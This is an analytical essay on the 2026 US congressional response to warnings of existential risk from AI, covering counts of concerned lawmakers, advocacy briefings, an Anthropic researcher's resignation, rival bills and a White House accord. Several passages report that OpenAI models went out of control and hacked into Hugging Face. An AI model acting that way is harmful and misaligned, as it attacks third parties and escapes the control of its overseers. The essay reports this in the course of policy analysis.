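Other politicians raised the subject at events where no well-known advocate was the main attraction. In June 2025, three months before the book came out, members of a House committee on China discussed the risks of AGI with an awareness that Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* called "unthinkable just months ago". In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes the discussion as turning "toward the existential", but one member also asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about AI-generated pornography.

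ControlAI started later in the United States than in Britain. By May 2026, with little more than one full-time employee, it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices.

### Counting what members of Congress have said

Two people have used AI models to count the members of Congress who take existential risk from AI seriously. For *What Washington says about AGI*, published in January, Roe (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. Roe checked the quotations he published and some of the scores, but he warns that the scores are noisy.

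Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members. Roe judged that roughly 20 took AGI seriously, and he lists 21. By his descriptions, eleven of the 21 were also worried about safety, three were partly or perhaps worried, and seven were not, mostly because they cared about beating China. Taking AGI seriously was not partisan, but the members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats.

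The November count is far higher. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, grades each member and finds that 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously (a grade of A or B). Chris Van Hollen, who has said that the most advanced models "pose risks for all of humanity today", has an A, and Chuck Schumer has a B. Claude assigned all the grades first, then Amram checked nearly every senator and changed a few grades. He checked the House less thoroughly, so the 42 is more reliable than the 120.

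The methods don't support concluding that the number of concerned members rose from about 14 to 162 in ten months. Roe's list contains only members who take AGI seriously, so it could miss someone who expects a catastrophe from less capable AI. The two counts used different models, prompts and grading scales, and Amram's covers the next Congress, which will include newly elected senators. Politicians' old statements also stay on the internet, so a count like this tends to grow even if nobody becomes more worried.

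Concern in Congress has still almost certainly risen, because several members spoke out for the first time in those months, but we cannot tell from these counts by how much. Roe has published his quotations and code, which costs about $300 to run, so someone could grade the January quotations on Amram's scale. It would be even more useful to date each statement and count how many members would already have earned an A or a B on 7 September 2026, the day before Coxon announced his resignation.

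Much of the increase may have come after that date. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that, two days after Coxon's post, lawmakers were calling for new rules. An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face also alarmed Congress. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

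### Private briefings and public fame

The case for private briefings rests mainly on evidence from Britain. The CAIS statement had been public since May 2023, but its famous signatures alone had brought in few legislators. When ControlAI began its campaign about eighteen months after the statement's release, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, according to lgonza. Sixteen months into the campaign, 125 British politicians had signed one.

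But ControlAI, unlike the signatories of the CAIS statement, explained the danger to politicians in person and asked them to sign something. Roughly 47 supporters signed without being persuaded in a meeting, which suggests that asking accounts for a good part of the result. A personal request still seems to work much better than a mass mailing. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza estimates that these produced five to ten supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per supporter, compared with about two meetings. This comparison overstates the effect of the meetings, since some attendees would have signed anyway.

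The briefings also depend on the names of famous researchers. García Martínez opens by citing Hinton and Bengio because she thinks she lacks the authority to make the case alone, and the first sentence of the British statement paraphrases the CAIS statement. Appeals to expert opinion did badly in the AI Impacts survey, but they may work better on politicians, who need to defend their signatures to colleagues and journalists. ControlAI could test whether the famous names help by leaving them out of a random half of its briefings.

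In Canada, the effect of the briefings is hard to separate from the influence of prominent scientists. Miotti says that ControlAI's work led to the parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, at which Tegmark and Bourgon testified. Hinton also spoke to a Senate committee, whose chair introduced him as the "Godfather of AI", according to the Senate of Canada. A senator who signed the statement after hearing Hinton and meeting Buteau probably could not say which of them had led to the signature. On the day Solomon avoided the question about existential risk, he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI developed by LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. Bengio's scientific reputation must have helped to win that money, though the briefings may also have contributed.

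Briefings explain much less of what happened in the United States. Even if ControlAI had persuaded all 18 members of Congress it met by May, they would make up only a ninth of the 162 in Amram's count. MIRI and others briefed more members, but nobody has published a total. Some members' statements suggest that public warnings influenced them instead. In Roe's collection, Representative Don Beyer says that Congress cannot ignore the risk while thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worry about it, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz cites experts who helped to create the technology. Bill Foster, a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, became worried without briefings or public warnings, by comparing AI with the evolution of deceptive animals.

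## The warnings of September 2026 and the response in Washington

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Yudkowsky had been making a similar argument for about twenty years, and most of Congress had ignored it. Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members called for action. By the end of the month President Trump had signed an executive order on "super intelligence", but it mainly changed the term federal agencies use for AI.

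The table starts in July because some of what looks like a response to Coxon was under way before he resigned.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar call for a ban on superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; OpenAI publishes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
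| 9 September | Serving Anthropic researchers support Coxon; a Republican asks for a special session of Congress |
| 10 September | Semafor reports that three senators are working on a bipartisan safety bill |
| 14 September | AI-related shares fall worldwide after company leaders call for slower development |
| Mid-September | Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra brief senators at Sanders's invitation |
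| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |
| 29 September | The Senate talks are at a standstill; Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord; Trump orders agencies to rename AI |

### The first three days

By 9 September the post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour, which opened its programme with the story. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported 115 million the same day, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million by the following afternoon. Even allowing for repeat views, the audience was far larger than the readership of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

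Several Anthropic employees supported Coxon. According to Stanciuc, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger also wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His colleague Samuel Marks added that extinction could come within a few years.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action by 11 September. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Ro Khanna published a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Moran, the Republican co-author of the Kill Switch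 Act, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) contrasted the rush of proposals with years of limited action.

### Two bills and a briefing

The bill with the best chance of passing was already in progress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was writing it with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Gold's sources thought nothing else could pass before 2027. Cruz said the bill was about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which does not obviously cover an AI that escapes human control.

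The draft became more ambitious over the next few days, or reporters learned more about what it already contained. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care". Companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm, and the commerce secretary could demand proof. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, added that the draft would override state AI laws.

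In mid-September, Sanders brought in some of the best-known advocates to brief senators: Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress. Gold described the event beforehand as a bipartisan briefing prompted by recent AI security incidents.

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September went much further than the Klobuchar–Cruz draft. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a second ban, on systems with "precursor" characteristics such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence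 had written safety rules. The department would then review companies' plans before development and approve systems before release. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Some campaigners were less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

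### The accord and the executive order

On 29 September Trump met the leaders of the biggest AI companies at the White House. The meeting produced a one-page safety accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but called it just "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

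A separate executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same legal definition as the old one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft another definition for Congress to consider. A week before the order, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

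The new name could cause trouble for advocates. They use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that does not exist yet and that they want nobody to build. If the word comes to mean any AI, including the software that sorts a federal agency's mail, a call to ban superintelligence will sound absurd to people who know only the official usage.

### What did not follow

The Republican leaders of both chambers showed little urgency. When Coxon resigned, the House had only four days of session left before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting broader AI regulation. "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated", said Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, but he thought Johnson didn't care.

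The Senate talks also failed to produce a bill in time. Gold (2026) reported on 11 September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that senators differed over how far to go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that Cruz and Klobuchar agreed no committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that a committee could now take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

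The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The executive order was the only one of the month's responses to have legal force by the end of September, and it required nothing of AI companies. Even the select committee, which Solender's sources thought had a decent chance, depended on Democrats winning the House and on their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, who was undecided.

### Five explanations

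At least five things could have caused the surge in attention: Coxon's position as an insider, years of groundwork by campaigners, the attack on Hugging Face, the visible progress of AI, and the coming elections. Several could have contributed, but each leaves different evidence. The surge of statements, the bills and the White House accord may also have had different causes.

If Coxon's credibility as an insider mattered, members of Congress should have started speaking up right after his post and mentioned it, and outsiders with the same message should have had less effect. The timing fits very well. Luna asked for her special session the next day, and Gold wrote that Coxon's warning had "jolted" some lawmakers awake while Congress was still away from Washington. The message was old, so its content cannot explain the response. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break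 the internet*, asked why Coxon had succeeded when so many similar warnings had not.

Hinton left Google in 2023 and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, but neither departure had results in Congress similar to Coxon's, so being an insider was not enough. Coxon's case differed in two ways that made him harder to dismiss. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so his warning cost him money. Colleagues who still worked there also said within a day that they shared his belief, which countered the usual suspicion that a former employee is exaggerating. It is impossible to tell from one case how much either difference mattered.

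**The attack on Hugging Face.** In July OpenAI admitted that some of its models had gone out of control and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. If the attack caused the surge, we would expect legislators to have acted before Coxon's post and given the attack as their reason, and some did. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July in light of OpenAI's admission, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Sanders and Casar announced their plan on 3 September after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Dahlkamp and Brugger's *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders complained that there was a frightening story almost every day about companies "losing control" of their technology.

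Coxon cannot have been the origin of the month's most radical bill, because its sponsors announced it five days before he resigned, though he may have won it publicity or supporters. The attack happened about seven weeks before the number of members demanding action suddenly jumped, so something else must have set off the jump.

If campaigners prepared the response, its leading figures should have known them before September, proposals should have existed in advance, and the bills should contain the campaigners' ideas. All three hold for Sanders. By April he had appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research and then decided that the field needed communicators more than further studies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the video as part of a wider drive that included sponsored social media content. Later that month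 Sanders hosted Tegmark at a forum he held on existential risk. His bill includes a ban, a pause and the pursuit of an international agreement, which resemble what MIRI has asked for, and "disempowerment" is the advocates' term.

Advocates may have had some influence in other cases. Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk years earlier. On 2 September, Steinhauser published an article urging Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to make an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI. When Xi visited Washington three weeks later, Khanna and Sanders asked for limits on AI to be part of the talks. Advocacy groups commented on the Klobuchar–Cruz draft before its release, but so did the AI companies, and nobody has published the comments.

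The influence of this groundwork is easy to overstate. Sanders and Casar had their own grievances against the industry. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building data centres, and Casar wanted Democrats to become "AI populists" who would stand up for workers against billionaires. They might have sought a ban without any help from Tegmark. The groundwork was also more limited than talk of a powerful lobby suggests. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that tried to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws, once appealed for donations because it would have to close within 30 days. Campaigners had also been at work in July and August, so their efforts alone cannot explain why so many members spoke up in the second week of September.

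A better test would compare the members who called for action between 8 and 11 September with those whom ControlAI, MIRI and others had briefed. If briefed members were much more likely to call for action than unbriefed members of the same party who had shown the same earlier interest in AI, the briefings would deserve a good deal of the credit.

If progress in AI caused the alarm, members would likely have talked about what the newest systems can do. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. That news might well have led people to take superintelligence more seriously, but none of the members whom Solender and Gold quote mentions it. The only person they quote on AI's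 growing abilities is Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who wrote of "a new chapter in AI capabilities".

AI progress probably mattered more gradually. Some Americans had objected to the CAIS statement on the grounds that AI was too limited to be a threat, and that objection was much harder to make by 2026. A model also has to be quite capable before it can hack another company. The advances therefore look more like a condition for the surge than its trigger. They also made every other cause more effective, including the advocates' arguments.

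Many Democrats blamed Republicans for inaction and promised to act after the midterms, as members of Congress who mainly wanted votes would be expected to do. Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be a top priority for the next Congress and that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. IAPP also treats the debate as part of the run-up to the midterms. But a minority party that sincerely wanted a law would talk the same way, because it could not pass one until it won a majority. There was also no obvious electoral reward, since only 6 percent of voters had put AI among their top two issues in early June.

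The election may explain why Democrats dominated the response and why so many members produced statements instead of legislation. Campaigning also took members away from Washington when public interest was highest. But the election can't explain a jump within three days, because its date had been known for years.

The most plausible account combines these causes. The hacking incidents gave a few legislators a reason to propose bills in the summer, and Coxon's post, with his colleagues' support, led many others to speak at once. Groundwork influenced what Sanders proposed, and the electoral calendar limited what anyone could pass. The evidence for the effects of the incidents and the post is much better than the evidence for the influence on Sanders, because it consists of dates and the sponsors' own stated reasons.

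### What the long-standing advocates contributed

Insiders drew nearly all the attention. Tegmark and Hinton had already been available for interviews all summer, and Soares's book had been out for a year. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with putting AI safety in the spotlight and describes growing alarm inside the industry.

However, the advocates may have helped to produce the insiders. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who has long wanted to build AGI, argues that Coxon belonged to an organised group of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work. Goertzel says this network helped Coxon time and spread his message. He means this as an accusation. If he is right about Coxon's history, it is also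 some of the best evidence of the advocates' influence, because their argument would have travelled from their writings to a young researcher, then into two companies, and finally to Congress.

The alleged orchestration needs evidence beyond the history, because someone can hold a belief for years and still decide on their own to resign. Goertzel himself accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Coxon's colleagues may have learned their views in the same circles, in which case their agreement is less independent than it looked to a congressman who saw it on X. But people who train these models know things about them that outsiders don't, and the colleagues could have reached the same conclusion from their work.

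The advocates' contacts mattered most after the post had spread. To hold a briefing within a week, a senator needs experts who will come at short notice and can explain the subject to people who know little about it, and Sanders already knew whom to ask. Without Hinton and Tegmark, he could presumably have found other witnesses, perhaps from the companies, but company employees would have been easier to attack as self-interested.

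The advocates' clearest contribution to policy is the idea of banning superintelligence altogether, although the bill proposing a ban had the worst prospects of the three. The Klobuchar–Cruz draft concerned weapons and reasonable precautions, and the Kill Switch Act responded directly to a security incident, so Congress might have produced both without Yudkowsky's writing. A bill outlawing a hypothetical machine because it might disempower humanity seems much less likely without the people who spent twenty years describing that machine.

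Insiders at AI companies also contributed. A statement of support from an OpenAI safety researcher probably helps the case for a ban more than another from MIRI, whose position is already well known.

### Attacks on effective altruism

The surge also gave the advocates more powerful opponents. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration accused effective altruism of promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and its donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Basu calls Amodei, the industry's most prominent supporter of slower development, a "MAGA bogeyman".

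In October, an article in a Stanford student newspaper made the accusation in more detail. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-enforced slowdown, and describes a network of political action committees, charities, research groups and advocacy organisations.

Much of this would be ordinary in a political campaign. MIRI and ControlAI campaign openly, and opponents of AI regulation have a well-funded super PAC of their own. Coordination does not show that people are wrong, but it matters when measuring support, because ten organisations with the same donors and friends are not ten independent judgements. Voters may also reasonably want to know who is paying for a video.

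The administration's critics are right that the movement's influence cannot explain the public's unease. Polls showed that Americans had turned against AI in general well before Coxon resigned, so attacking effective altruists does nothing to address their concerns.

Others object that the movement has done too little to stop AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. This is almost the reverse of Wang's charge, but both could be partly true, because the movement includes people who build AI at Anthropic and people who want to shut Anthropic down. A president who treats them as one conspiracy overlooks this disagreement, as does a campaigner who treats them as one interest group. The disagreement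 is the main reason the advocates could not agree on what to ask for in September.

### Marketing and self-interest

Some critics think the warnings serve the AI companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. Lennard says executives are becoming enormously rich while they talk of the apocalypse, and makes the common complaint that such talk distracts from present harms.

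As history, Ball's claim is wrong. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and he wants all three to stop.

Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He had left before any of his shares vested, so he lacked that financial motive, but executives who made similar warnings and kept their shares may have had it.

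If talk of catastrophe works as advertising, AI shares should rise when the industry's leaders give such warnings. On 14 September these shares fell worldwide, after leaders of some of the largest companies had called for slower progress. This is only a rough test, because investors may have been reacting to the prospect of slower growth or regulation rather than to the talk of danger. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies critics mostly have in mind, also had no publicly traded shares that day, so the fall is weak evidence about them.

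Later in the month Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares list everything that could go wrong because investors can sue them for leaving something out. That may explain the warning, although sceptics can read it as a boast.

A more serious version of the charge is that companies use warnings to get the regulation they want. OpenAI's Lehane was open about this. "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it", he wrote the day after Coxon's post, and he urged Congress to prefer action to "policy perfection". Companies were commenting on a Senate draft that would replace state AI laws with a federal standard, a change the industry had long wanted. If Congress passed a weak standard, the companies could end up with fewer rules than before.

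The same draft would have let the government block a company's models, which is an odd thing for a company to seek. And self-interest can't explain why current employees endorsed a bill that would outlaw what their employers are trying to build. Probably many insiders are sincerely frightened and their companies' lobbyists are taking advantage of the situation anyway. Advocates who welcome the companies' support for "regulation" therefore need to read the text of the proposals closely.

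The accord of 29 September partly supports the critics. Companies whose leaders had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier signed a document whose instructions, in Basu's summary, were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) notes that they signed while calls for tighter controls were growing. In fairness to Amodei, refusing to sign would not have produced a stricter law.

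### Whether extreme predictions cost credibility

Some lawmakers did not believe Coxon. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who bring extreme predictions to a congressional office usually damage their own credibility. Many advocates also worry about losing credibility this way, which is one reason some prefer to start with nearer-term harms.

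One reply to the charge of exaggeration is that a person who really expects extinction cannot honestly predict something milder. That is a good answer, but it does not help to persuade anyone. ControlAI's experience in Britain is more useful to campaigners, because it suggests that politicians will sign a text about extinction if the warning comes from famous scientists and company heads instead of the campaigners themselves.

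The anonymous Democrat's own position also complicates the complaint. They said Congress needed a better grasp of AI and supported a select committee, partly because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about the subject. A warning can evidently move a politician to support a modest proposal even if they don't accept the warning's central claim. But a deadline as short as Coxon's carries a risk that vaguer warnings avoid, because sceptics in Congress will be able to quote him if the decade ends without a catastrophe.
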